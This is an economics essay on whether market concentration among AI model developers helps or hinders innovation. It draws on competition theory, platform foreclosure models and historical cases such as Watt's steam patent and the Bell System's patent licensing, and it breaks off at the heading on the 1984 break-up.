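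Invention can itself raise margins, so the researchers also estimated the curve using three policy changes that had little to do with invention: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market, and remedies imposed by the British competition authority. The curve hardly changed. It was also steeper where firms were closer in technology, as the model predicts. When the researchers measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had a similar shape, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

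### How well the curve has held up

In one of the later tests that Griffith and Van Reenen review, Hashmi ran the analysis on US firms and found that innovation fell as competition rose. When he let leaders in the model move more than one step ahead, innovation could rise, fall or follow an inverted U as competition increased, depending on how far apart the firms were. British industries may have been more evenly matched than American ones, but Hashmi warned that differences between the datasets could also explain the conflicting results.

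Correa re-tested the original model and found a break in 1982, when the US set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Innovation rose with competition before then, but he found no relationship afterwards. FORRT's online atlas of replications classes the outcome of his test as "mixed" in its entry *Competition and Innovation*. A Japanese replication with the same title used data from 1964 to 2006. It found the same inverted U when it fitted one curve to all the data, but the curve was fragile when its slope could differ across decades and industries.

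A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), makes the simpler objection that, without the fitted line, the dots in the original graph look like a curve that rises and flattens out. This is a fair criticism of the graph but less so of the estimate, which compares each industry with itself over time, something a plain scatter of dots can't show. Still, a fitted curve with only one bend will often turn downwards even if the true relationship merely levels off.

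Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original paper, so she is partly judging her own work. The rising half of the curve seems more reliable, because most of the doubt is about whether innovation falls when competition is very tough.

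The curve is also hard to apply to AI. Shapiro points out that the industries in its data are far broader than real markets, and that their margins are mostly between zero and 10%. An AI developer could sit at either end of the curve, depending on whether its margin includes the cost of training. It may earn a lot on each request but still lose money overall because it hasn't recovered that cost. Anthropic also doesn't resemble the idle leader in the economic model behind the curve, since it released Claude Opus 5 within days of a strong Chinese rival's release.

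### Evidence on Schumpeter's side

ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), an article from a US think tank, reports a new statistical review of 95 studies with 655 estimates, in which larger firms did better on innovation on average. But a firm's size doesn't show how much competition it faces, since three giant firms can compete harder than thirty small ones that each have a town to themselves. An older survey that Shapiro cites found that research spending grows roughly in proportion to a firm's size, while the number of innovations grows more slowly. Larger firms also devote more of their research to small improvements and better production methods, largely as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

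Griffith and Van Reenen mention a 2020 study by Kang of all the cartels that the US government has prosecuted. Firms innovated more while the cartels operated than after the government broke them up, apparently because the extra profits paid for research. This supports Schumpeter's view of how innovation is financed, although it doesn't show that customers were better off.

A well-known example from a technology market is the chip maker Intel and its smaller rival AMD. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled how the two companies set prices and research budgets and how computer buyers decided when to upgrade. They fitted the model to data on the PC processor market and then simulated that market without AMD. In the simulation, processor quality improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices cost consumers about $12 billion a year.

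In this simulation, Intel keeps innovating without AMD because processors last for years. Once most people own one, Intel competes with its own past sales and can sell them another only if it is clearly better. Without AMD, Intel also keeps more of what buyers will pay for the improvement. Nobody has observed this market without AMD, so the finding depends on the simulation, and the 4.2% gain in innovation is small compared with what buyers lose through higher prices.

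The Intel case also applies poorly to rented AI. A customer who uses a model through an API doesn't own a lasting product and keeps paying for each request, even if the model never improves. An AI monopolist would therefore face much less competition from its own past sales than Intel did.

### Shapiro's reconciliation

Shapiro, an economist who also worked on US merger policy, argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. He says that much of the literature treats "more competition" as more copying or thinner margins, which naturally makes invention look unrewarding. He would rather ask whether a firm that offers something better can win customers. His three principles are:

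- **Contestability:** firms invent more when a better product would win or protect profitable sales.
- **Appropriability:** firms invent more when they can keep more of the value of what they invent, and rapid copying reduces this.
- **Synergies:** firms invent more when they can combine the different assets that an invention needs.

Shapiro also gives a short formula for a firm's gain from inventing. Let $X_0$ be the units it would sell without the invention and $M_0$ its margin on each, and let $\Delta X$ and $\Delta M$ be the increases that the invention brings:

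$$\Delta\pi = X_0\,\Delta M + M_0\,\Delta X + \Delta M\,\Delta X$$

Without the invention, the monopolist with no threat would sell 20 units at a margin of 20. The invention raises both by 10, so it gains 200 + 200 + 100 = 500. The monopolist that would otherwise lose its market would earn nothing without the invention, so it gains 30 × 30 = 900. The newcomer would also earn nothing without it, and gains 40 × 20 = 800. The same formula covers all three cases because $X_0$ and $M_0$ are the firm's sales and margin if it does not innovate, which may be much lower than they are today.

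Shapiro applies the principles to mergers. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme treatments for the rare genetic disorder Pompe disease. The commission's chairman said that economics had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thinks that was the wrong lesson. He argues that if only two firms are racing towards the same invention, authorities should presume that a merger will slow it, unless the companies can show that it would bring synergies or let them keep more of the value.

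### What drives AI developers to improve their models

The leading developers have strong reasons to invent because their market is contestable. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google lost more than half its share of API spending in one year even though its model was close to the best, so a company that stopped improving its models would probably lose far more. The pressure is weaker where customers can't easily switch, as with a hospital that has spent months testing a tool built on one model.

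Appropriability, a developer's ability to profit from its own innovations, is more doubtful. Rivals catch up within months, and the price of a given level of ability falls fast. If rivals caught up within days, nobody could justify spending billions on training. OpenRouter's spending figures for closed models suggest that, for now, customers pay a lot for a short lead.

Rapid ageing also weakens the replacement effect. A company whose best model will be worth little in a year has few profits from it to protect. The effect should be stronger where AI threatens an older and more durable business. Griffith and Van Reenen describe Google's dominance of web search, where it earns its money from advertising. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace some of those searches, so Google gains less from a good one than a company with no search business does. Once OpenAI offers one, Google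 would lose those searches whether or not it had its own chatbot, so its position is closer to that of the threatened monopolist.

Synergies mostly favour the existing leaders and their partners, because they hold complementary assets, such as computing power, that newcomers often lack. Deals between developers and cloud companies can combine these assets and speed up invention, but they can also make the market less contestable by leaving newcomers short of chips.

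Together, the principles suggest that today's leaders have good reason to keep improving their models, more because they compete with each other than because they are large. A merger of two of them would remove some of that rivalry and could narrow the range of methods that developers try. Arrow thought it important to study many approaches in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which will work. Shapiro adds that one company finds this hard to do, and cites Intel's difficulty in developing two rival processor designs at once.

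### The customers' inventions

This theory covers a firm's reasons to improve what it sells, but almost nothing about what its buyers invent. In Arrow's example, the buyers simply consume 40 units. If one of those units were a start-up's access to an AI model, the calculation would omit both the start-up's software and the loss of that software after a price rise. In Shapiro's formula, a higher margin counts only as a reward for the owner.

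Arrow's remarks on research come closest to addressing downstream innovation. He noted that information is a major input to further invention, and that people tend to underestimate its value to them because they can't foresee what they will discover. When its owner charges for it, they use too little. A model owner could therefore have strong reasons to build a better model even when its customers have little reason to build on it.

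## What changes when the innovators are the monopolist's customers?

When a start-up builds a new product on a rented general-purpose AI model and the product sells, the model's owner sells more requests and has more reason to improve the model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analyzed the consequences in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995).

### Improvements that raise each other's value

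Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the term "innovational complementarity" to describe how improving a general-purpose technology makes its users' research more productive, and how better uses make the technology more worth improving. If a model learns to recognise drug names reliably, a medical note-taking start-up can add a tool that drafts prescriptions, and the fees for that tool's extra requests help pay for the next model.

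The trouble is that each side pays the whole cost of its own effort but gets only part of the value. To see how much this matters, let $z$ be the owner's effort on the model and $t$ the start-up's effort on its software, with invented numbers for the value they create together:

$$V = 4z + 4t + zt$$

The efforts cost $z^2$ and $t^2$, and the last term in $V$ is the complementarity. If the two firms split $V$ equally, each does best with an effort of 1 plus a quarter of the other's, so both choose 1.33. A single firm that chose both efforts would set each at 4. Splitting $V$ would halve each effort even without the complementarity. The complementarity lowers each effort further, to a third of the single firm's level, because each firm's low effort also reduces the return on the other's.

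| Arrangement | Owner's effort | Start-up's effort | Value minus both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8.9 |
| One firm chooses both efforts | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Model already at 4, equal split | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Model already at 4, start-up keeps everything | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Start-up keeps everything, and the owner knew it would | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The table offers support for both sides of the argument about concentration. In the second row, a single coordinating owner gets the best result, but only if it can write clinical software as well as the start-up can and thinks of the same ideas. Once a good model exists, nearly free access does equally well without anyone coordinating (fourth row). But if the owner expects to earn nothing, it never makes the effort, and the result is the worst in the table.

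Customers also affect each other. Suppose a legal start-up with the same numbers starts renting the model. The owner now earns income from two customers on each improvement, so it raises its effort from 1.33 to 2.86. The clinical start-up then raises its own from 1.33 to 1.71, although nothing in medicine has changed. Neither start-up gets paid for helping the other, so each puts in less effort than the other would like. This favours letting in as many kinds of user as possible, including those who can't pay much yet.

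CERRE's *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), a report from a European think tank on regulation, predicts that outside access will speed up innovation by lowering entry barriers and letting firms specialise. It also notes that before requiring access, a regulator has to decide which part of the system to open, to whom, on what technical and commercial terms, and at what price. The table suggests that price is the hardest of these decisions, because the best price before a model exists differs from the best price afterwards.

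### Agreeing terms before the work starts

Economists who study patents have faced a similar problem. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Scotchmer (1991) complained that most of the literature considered inventions in isolation, although most inventors build on earlier work. The profit from a follow-on invention has to reward both its inventor and the inventor of the earlier work that made it possible.

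Suppose a developer has an idea worth 10 that would cost 6 to develop and requires an input that another firm owns. If they bargain over the input's price after development, the developer has already spent the 6 and can't get the input elsewhere. The owner takes half of the 10, leaving the developer with 5, one less than it spent. The developer can foresee this, so it never starts, and the two firms lose a possible joint gain of 4. Economists call this hold-up, and it can happen even when the owner has no ill will and asks only for an even share.

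If they agree on terms beforehand, they bargain over the gain of 4 instead. An even split gives each of them 2, so the owner charges a fee of 2 rather than the 5 it would have asked for later, and the developer goes ahead.

Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, studied such agreements along with the breadth and length of patents. They found that the first inventor generally can't collect all the profit from later inventions. Suppose the input itself cost 9 to create and earns 6 from other uses. Together the two inventions are worth 16 and cost 15, so both are worth making. But the owner expects only 8, the 6 from other uses plus its fee of 2, so it won't spend the 9. A single firm would make both. Green and Scotchmer concluded that patents should last longer when different firms make the successive inventions than when one firm makes them all.

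Advance agreements also fail when the owner doesn't know the developer's costs. Suppose some ideas worth 10 cost 6 to develop and others cost only 3. A fee of 4 lets all of them at least break even, while a fee of 7 makes the costlier ones unprofitable. If more than 57% (4 ÷ 7) of the ideas cost 3, the owner earns more by charging 7, and the ideas that cost 6 go undeveloped. The developer could prove its costs by showing the owner its plans, but the owner might then build the product itself.

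A published API price works partly like a licence agreed in advance, because the start-up knows the price before it writes any code. But the owner can usually change the terms later, so the start-up can rely on them only for the near future. A long contract would protect the start-up better, but a two-person company usually takes the standard terms, while large hospital suppliers can negotiate such a contract.

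Public funding is another option. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, note that Americans also reward research through prizes and contracts. These can pay the first inventor without charging later inventors, but somebody has to decide in advance what is worth paying for.

### Why a monopolist may want its customers to thrive

The owner needs its customers, even though hold-up makes it look like a threat to them. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, illustrate this with a company that has a monopoly on a game console. If independent studios compete, the games are worth $100 to each user. If the console maker takes over the games market and offers a poorer selection, they are worth $70, and buyers will pay $30 less for the console. The takeover is profitable only if the console maker earns more than $30 per user from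 the games, which normally means it is good at supplying them.

By this reasoning, a model owner that wanted to make as much money as possible would help its API customers and charge more as their products improved. Farrell and Weiser call the principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies". They find it often persuasive, but list eight situations in which it fails:

1. A regulator caps the platform's price. The owner can't profit from better applications by charging more for the platform, so it tries to profit from the applications directly. The old Bell telephone monopoly, with its regulated line charges, rented out handsets at inflated rates.
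2. The owner wants to charge some customers more than others. A cable company might block video streaming over its internet service because streaming undercuts its expensive premium channels.
3. An application could help a rival platform, or become one. Microsoft attacked Netscape's web browser because programs written for the browser might one day have run on any operating system.
4. The two sides fail to agree, as in the hold-up example.
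5. The owner misjudges its own interest. Apple tied its early operating system to its own computers and lost the chance to become the main supplier of operating systems.
6. The owner fears that once it opens its platform, the law won't let it close it again, so it never opens it.
7. The owner sets its access terms with an eye to what regulators will do next.
8. Some people use the applications without the platform, so controlling the applications brings in money that the platform never could.

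Several of these exceptions fit AI well. A coding start-up that sees which suggestions programmers accept could use that record to train its own model, and it can already send requests to other suppliers. Anthropic's ban on using its service to train a competing model makes sense as protection against such training. The eighth exception applies too, because many AI applications run on several companies' models.

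All eight exceptions give the owner reasons to close a platform that would be better open. Farrell and Weiser saw no comparable reasons for a monopolist to open one that would be better closed. So when an owner's choice is bad for society, it is more likely to be too restrictive than too open. But Farrell and Weiser don't estimate how often the exceptions occur, and they wrote about consoles, telephones and operating systems, whose owners faced less competition than AI developers do.

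### When cutting off a customer pays

A simple calculation shows when an owner would gain by refusing to supply a rival. Suppose it earns a margin of 2 on each of a start-up's users through the start-up's API fees, and 8 on each user of its own competing product. Cutting the start-up off loses 2 on every user and gains 8 on each one who switches to the owner's product. If a share $d$ of them switch, the cut-off pays when

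$$8d > 2, \quad \text{so} \quad d > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

With other margins, the threshold is the API margin divided by the margin on the owner's product.

The start-up's response matters more than the exact figures. If it can move to another supplier within a week, hardly any of its users switch, and the owner loses a customer for little gain. Other customers may also get nervous and leave. Suppose the rest of the API business is worth ten times as much as this start-up's, and 5% of it leaves. That adds a loss of 1 per user and raises the threshold from 25% to 37.5%.

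The owner can sometimes profit from slowing a start-up's service even when cutting it off would lose money. Suppose the start-up has 100 users. The owner gains 8 for each user who switches to its own product and loses 2 for each user who leaves the start-up. If 20 users would choose the owner's product after a cut-off, the owner would gain 160 and lose 200, so it keeps supplying. If it only slows the service, perhaps 10 impatient users leave and 4 of them choose the owner's product, so the owner gains 32 and loses 20. Slowing the service works better here because the users who care most about speed are also the most likely to move to the faster product.

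Farrell and Weiser's argument implies that the owner could raise its price instead of cutting off the start-up. If the start-up's product is better and earns 11 per user before paying for the model, an API margin of 9 earns the owner more than a cut-off could and still leaves the start-up 2. The owner can't easily charge that if it sells to everyone at one published price, because customers with cheap alternatives would leave. So a cut-off is most tempting when the owner charges everyone the same price and the rival can't switch suppliers quickly. For the same reason, a law that stopped owners from charging rivals more, but didn't require them to keep supplying, could make cut-offs more common.

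### Worse service, biased routing and withheld models

The formal version of *The Inference Bottleneck*, which Gaston Besanson published in April 2026, extends this reasoning to an AI company that competes with its own API customers. The quality of each product is

$$Q = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)e$$

where $q$ is the quality of the service that the product gets from the model, such as speed and reliability, and $e$ is the developer's own effort. The weight $\alpha$ is how much of the product depends on the model. Besanson puts it at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

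The owner gives its own product better service than its rivals' when

$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\,[(1-s_U)+s] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}$$

The left side is what the owner gains downstream, where $m$ is the margin on its own product, $s_U$ is that product's market share and $s$ is the share of each rival. The right side is the API income it loses because poorer service drives developers away. That loss depends on the API price $p$, the chance $\rho$ that a developer is in the market, and how strongly that chance responds to service quality, $\eta$. A high downstream margin makes unequal service more attractive, while a high API price or developers who leave easily make it less so, as the 8 and the 2 did above.

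However, the condition combines two gains. The term $1-s_U$ comes from improving the owner's product, and the term $s$ comes from taking users from a rival whose service gets worse. If the owner has 30% of the market and each rival has 5%, the first term is 0.70 and the second is 0.05. Most of the predicted gap then comes from good service for the owner's product, which its users would welcome, and little from sabotage.

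The theory matters for innovation mainly because developers who get poor service improve their software less. They sell less, so each improvement earns them less. Their users get slower software and fewer improvements.

The problem is worse once a start-up has built its product. Suppose it earns 10 with good service, could earn 9 with another supplier, and would pay 3 to switch. The owner can degrade the service until the start-up earns only 6, and the start-up will still stay, because switching would also leave it with 6. Developers who foresee this may never enter. This is the same hold-up problem, but the owner lowers service quality instead of charging a fee.

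Besanson adds two other ways an AI owner can favour its own products. An AI assistant that picks tools for its user can be biased towards its owner's tools. The owner has more reason to do this when its margins are high, when users pay little attention and when outsiders can't see how the assistant chooses. The owner can also keep its strongest model for selected customers. It gains more from this when that model is further ahead and when more customers are excluded.

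Besanson's main example of a restricted model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about a dozen partners in April 2026, leaving out roughly 95% of its paying customers. The partners included competitors such as Google and Microsoft. Besanson accepts that a restriction like this can benefit society if it prevents enough harm. He argues that the advantage lasts as long as the owner withholds the model. That seems too strong, because the advantage would also end when another developer released an equally good model.

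The paper's theory is more useful than its numbers. Besanson chose many of the values by judgement, and nobody had systematically measured the service gaps he discusses. On a scale from 0 to 1, he gives an implied gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. The theory includes only one supplier, so a developer's option to leave for a competitor appears only as part of $\eta$.

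The Google figure can't come from the paper's own formula. In its solution, the owner gives its own product a quality of $\alpha m s_U(1-s_U)$ divided by a cost that Besanson sets at 1. With his values for Google, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 0.4$, that quality is at most 0.08 at any market share, and the gap can't be larger than the quality. OpenAI's figure has the same problem. The estimated loss to society, $35 billion to $95 billion a year, depends on these gaps and on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user, so it deserves little weight.

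The reasoning behind Anthropic's low figure is more convincing. Besanson estimates that about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and the API, so it would lose far more by driving those customers away than it could gain in consumer chat. He is less sure about coding, where Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's models. That concern has probably grown since April, because Menlo Ventures estimates that model owners now take most of what businesses spend on AI coding.

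Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage or a change in what customers were asking for could look the same from outside.

### Buying the customer instead

An owner can also end the conflict by merging with its customer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, analyse one developer that builds on an owner's model and can switch to a newcomer's model in a second period. The developer's effort, which also sets the quality and use of its product, is

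$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\eta)(\theta-w)}{2c}$$

In this paper, $\eta$ is a model's openness, meaning the documentation, tools and access to weights that make it easier to adapt. The developer earns $\theta$ per unit of use, pays the owner a fee $w$, and has adaptation costs that rise with $c$.

Openness helps the developer now, but some of what the owner publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt. Experience, however, favors the first model, because the more the developer uses it, the cheaper it becomes to adapt further, and this know-how doesn't carry over to the newcomer's model. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this learning $k$.

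In the main analysis, a merger removes the fee, so the developer's first-period effort rises. The merger also commits the developer to the owner's model, so it can't switch when a better-suited one comes along. The table shows both effects for the paper's illustrative values ($\theta = 5$, $c = 1$, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5).

| | First-period effort | Second-period effort |
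|---|---|---|
| Weak learning ($k = 0.05$), independent | 3.1 | 14.1, on the newcomer's model |
| Weak learning, merged | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong learning ($k = 0.25$), independent | 5.1 | 12.9, on the first model |
| Strong learning, merged | 6.3 | 16.0 |

With weak learning, the merger doubles the developer's effort at first, but the developer then loses the better option. Consumers end up with about half the benefit. With strong learning, the developer would have stayed anyway, so the merger only removes the fee, and consumers gain in both periods.

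In the same analysis, forcing owners to be open can leave society worse off, a result Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". When learning is strong, the owner charges a low fee at first because early use ties the developer to its model. If a rule required full openness, the developer could leave easily, so the owner would have no reason to keep the fee low and would raise it. With the paper's illustrative numbers, however, the trap appears only in about the top 4% of the range of learning strengths considered. Elsewhere the rule does no harm or helps. The trap can also disappear if the developer's know-how carries over to the new model.

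In Besanson's analysis, the AI model's owner keeps competing with the developers it supplies, whereas the merger in Xu and colleagues' analysis leaves no independent developers to mistreat. OpenAI is in both positions, since it sells clinical tools that compete with Abridge's and has bought Torch. Both analyses take the quality of the underlying model as given, so they leave out the effect Bresnahan and Trajtenberg began with, in which customers' success pays for better models.

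Xu and colleagues also consider a merged firm that can still use the newcomer's model for part of its work. Whenever it does, consumers are better off than under a complete tie. But if the firm has enough experience with its own model, it will use that model for everything, even where customers would be better off with the newcomer's. An authority reviewing such a purchase would need to ask which models the start-up would use afterwards, as well as which ones the contract allowed.

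## Did earlier general-purpose technologies advance faster when tightly held or when opened?

Steam power and the telephone are the most useful historical cases for checking these theories, because in each, one firm controlled an important part of the technology and then lost that control on a known date. The telephone monopoly also invented the transistor, the basic component of modern computers and also a general-purpose technology. Electricity is a useful contrast because it took decades to change how factories worked, for reasons that had little to do with who owned it.

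### Watt's patent on the steam engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of mines. It wasted coal because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it again. This mattered little at coal mines, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, had to ship their coal from Wales. James Watt added a separate condenser, a second vessel in which the steam cooled while the main cylinder stayed hot. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

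Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for the improved Newcomen engines of the time, 18 million for Watt's first engines and 26 million for his later ones. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They made little of the hardware themselves and earned their profit from a yearly fee equal to a third of what each mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine.

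That left the mines with two-thirds of the saving, but their owners came to resent the fee, partly because it peaked in the wet winter months when the mines produced least. Engineers who wanted to improve the engine had a bigger complaint because, Nuvolari reports, Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to them. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed an engine that used the same steam in more than one cylinder, and Boulton and Watt obstructed his attempts to perfect it. This is close to the hold-up problem described earlier, since Hornblower's invention needed a part that someone else owned. Some mines put up unlicensed engines anyway, but in 1799 the courts upheld the patent.

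Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, argue that Watt's use of the law may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. While his patent ran, until 1800, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year, compared with more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. Fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Several engineers brought out improvements by 1804, which suggests they had been waiting for the patent to expire. Boldrin and Levine also think Watt would have done well with much less protection. His firm had broken even by 1783, and after 1800 it kept its prices up and still received more orders, although Nuvolari notes that the Cornish mines stopped ordering from it. Another inventor's patent also held Watt back, by keeping him from using the crank, the simplest way to turn a wheel, until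 1794.

The horsepower figures compare before and after without an unaffected group, and British industry was growing anyway. The fivefold gain in efficiency also looks too large for a typical engine. By Nuvolari's figures, the best Cornish engines of the early 1840s were about four times as efficient as Watt's later engines, and the average engine was about twice as efficient.

Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam engines developed only after 1800, but they blame causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They argue that the patent may even have helped, because the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick revived high-pressure steam, which others thought obsolete, to get around it. They also argue that Watt's patent covered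 only the condenser because English law did not allow patents on general ideas, according to a summary in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010). Boldrin and Levine thank them for corrections, but Selgin and Turner reply in *Watt, Again?* that Boldrin and Levine's book still exaggerates the harm the patent did.

A later study of the firm's archives, *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, describes Boulton and Watt as reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. This is hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's account unless they became more lenient over time.

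The two sides are partly arguing about different engines. A high-pressure engine could work without a condenser, so Watt's patent couldn't stop Trevithick from building one. But the design that later dominated in Cornwall combined high pressure with a condenser, and before 1800 nobody could have built it legally without Boulton and Watt's permission. The patent probably did less harm to steam power as a whole than Boldrin and Levine suggest, but it could have held back the most fuel-efficient pumping engines. More broadly, MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, found no consensus among historians on whether early patent systems encouraged invention.

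### The Cornish engine reports

For about a decade after Watt's steam engine patent expired, Cornish mine owners enjoyed the end of the fees but neglected their engines, and efficiency did not rise sharply. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published each engine's design, operating methods and duty (the work it did per bushel of coal). At about the same time, Trevithick built a high-pressure condensing engine and left others free to copy it. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to above 50 million foot-pounds, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. Most of the gain came from many small changes that could not be credited to any one person.

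Nuvolari calls this "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for rival firms freely sharing technical information and building on each other's improvements. He gives several reasons why it worked in Cornwall. Engineers had no good theory of the steam engine, so the best guide to a new design was how the old ones had performed. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a good published result helped an engineer find the next job. Memories of Boulton and Watt also made people wary of monopolies.

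Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Cornwall was the country's most active centre of steam engineering. Nuvolari interprets this as a sign that they understood the benefits of sharing. But even Trevithick, who set the example of sharing, didn't reject patents on principle. He took out three of the six patents granted to Cornish engineers after 1811.

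Opening a technology can mean letting people use it or telling them how it works. Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, and Cornish mines began publishing reports on their engines' design and performance in 1811. Efficiency in Cornwall rose mainly after the reports began, but Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What the telephone monopoly paid for

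By 1956 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. The local companies bought all their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell Labs did the group's research and had 6,000 staff in 1950, a third of them professional scientists and engineers.

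Bell Labs is probably the best example for Schumpeter's side of the argument. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, and laid the foundations of information theory. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains that when AT&T set up the laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which part of science would help with telephones. The company paid for basic research, assuming that some part of such a large business would eventually use the results. A small firm could hardly have made that bet. Regulation also helped by tying AT&T's permitted profits to a set rate of return, which gave the company little reason to cut research.

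But a monopolist can pay for an invention and then leave it unused. A government investigation in 1934 reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. In the same year, Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs developed an answering machine. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) recounts that AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded, and treats this as a case of Arrow's replacement effect.

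### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for Bell, and in 1956 the case ended in a much milder settlement. Bell stayed whole but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents royalty-free, 1.3% of all US patents then in force. It could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

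Watzinger and colleagues used this event to measure what the patents had been holding back. An inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it after 1956, even though it was now free, so citations from other companies give a measure of follow-on innovation. They took 4,533 Bell patents issued before the lawsuit and compared them with 70,180 patents from the same year and the same technical field that other inventors had cited equally often up to 1949. Their estimates give these average citations per patent per year:

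| | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Patents receive fewer citations as they age, so both rows fall. Annual citations per patent fell by 0.020 less for the Bell patents than for the comparison group. Without the decree, the Bell patents would have received about 0.115 citations a year each, so the decree raised follow-on innovation by 17% (0.020 ÷ 0.115). Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. The gap opened in 1955, a year before the decree, probably because Bell had already offered to license its patents and the negotiations were becoming known. It closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

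General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT provide a good check on this result. They did not benefit because they already had agreements to use Bell's patents, and their citations did not rise. If Bell's technology had become more useful in 1955, these companies should have cited it more too. Former Bell employees and their collaborators did not drive the increase, since their citations to Bell patents fell.

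Small newcomers did most of the follow-on inventing. Firms and individuals with fewer than ten patents, whose first patent application was less than ten years old, increased their citations by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, with lower rates for companies that offered it patents in return. Newcomers had few patents to offer, so they faced higher rates and harder negotiations.

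Bell built on its own patents somewhat less, but the increase among other companies more than made up for it. Bell's total patenting grew only slightly more slowly than that of similar firms, and its researchers concentrated more on telephones, the only business still open to it.

#### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

Almost none of the extra citations came from inventions related to telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Other firms could now use Bell's designs for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to make equipment was "rather a useless thing" if a firm couldn't sell it. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free licensing does little for innovation when the patent owner still controls access to customers.

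This depends on the assumption that free patents would otherwise have helped telephone inventors as much as others. The researchers found no sign that telephone technology was running out of ideas, which makes the assumption more plausible. The decree also banned Bell from every other industry, so a newcomer making measuring instruments or audio equipment gained both free patents and a guarantee that Bell would never compete with it. The 17% figure combines the effects of both, which the study can't separate.

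#### The transistor

Bell had already opened the transistor, its most important invention, before the decree. The lawsuit was still pending, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. In 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a factory visit. Afterwards, 30 companies each paid a $25,000 advance on future royalties for a licence on standard terms.

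Citations to the transistor-related patents began to exceed those to the comparison group in 1953, with an estimated increase of 52%. The gap did not widen much when the decree cut royalties to zero in 1956. Standard licensing terms and good instruction seem to explain most of the increase, although royalties had already fallen to 2% of sales. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52% at face value, since other inventors might have built on such an exceptional invention anyway.

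Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, thought the government's antitrust lawsuit against Bell was one of the most important events in the early history of the commercial semiconductor industry. The Bell case provides evidence against both sides of the debate, because a monopoly paid for the transistor's development and government pressure then led to a commercial industry based on it.

### The 1984 break-up

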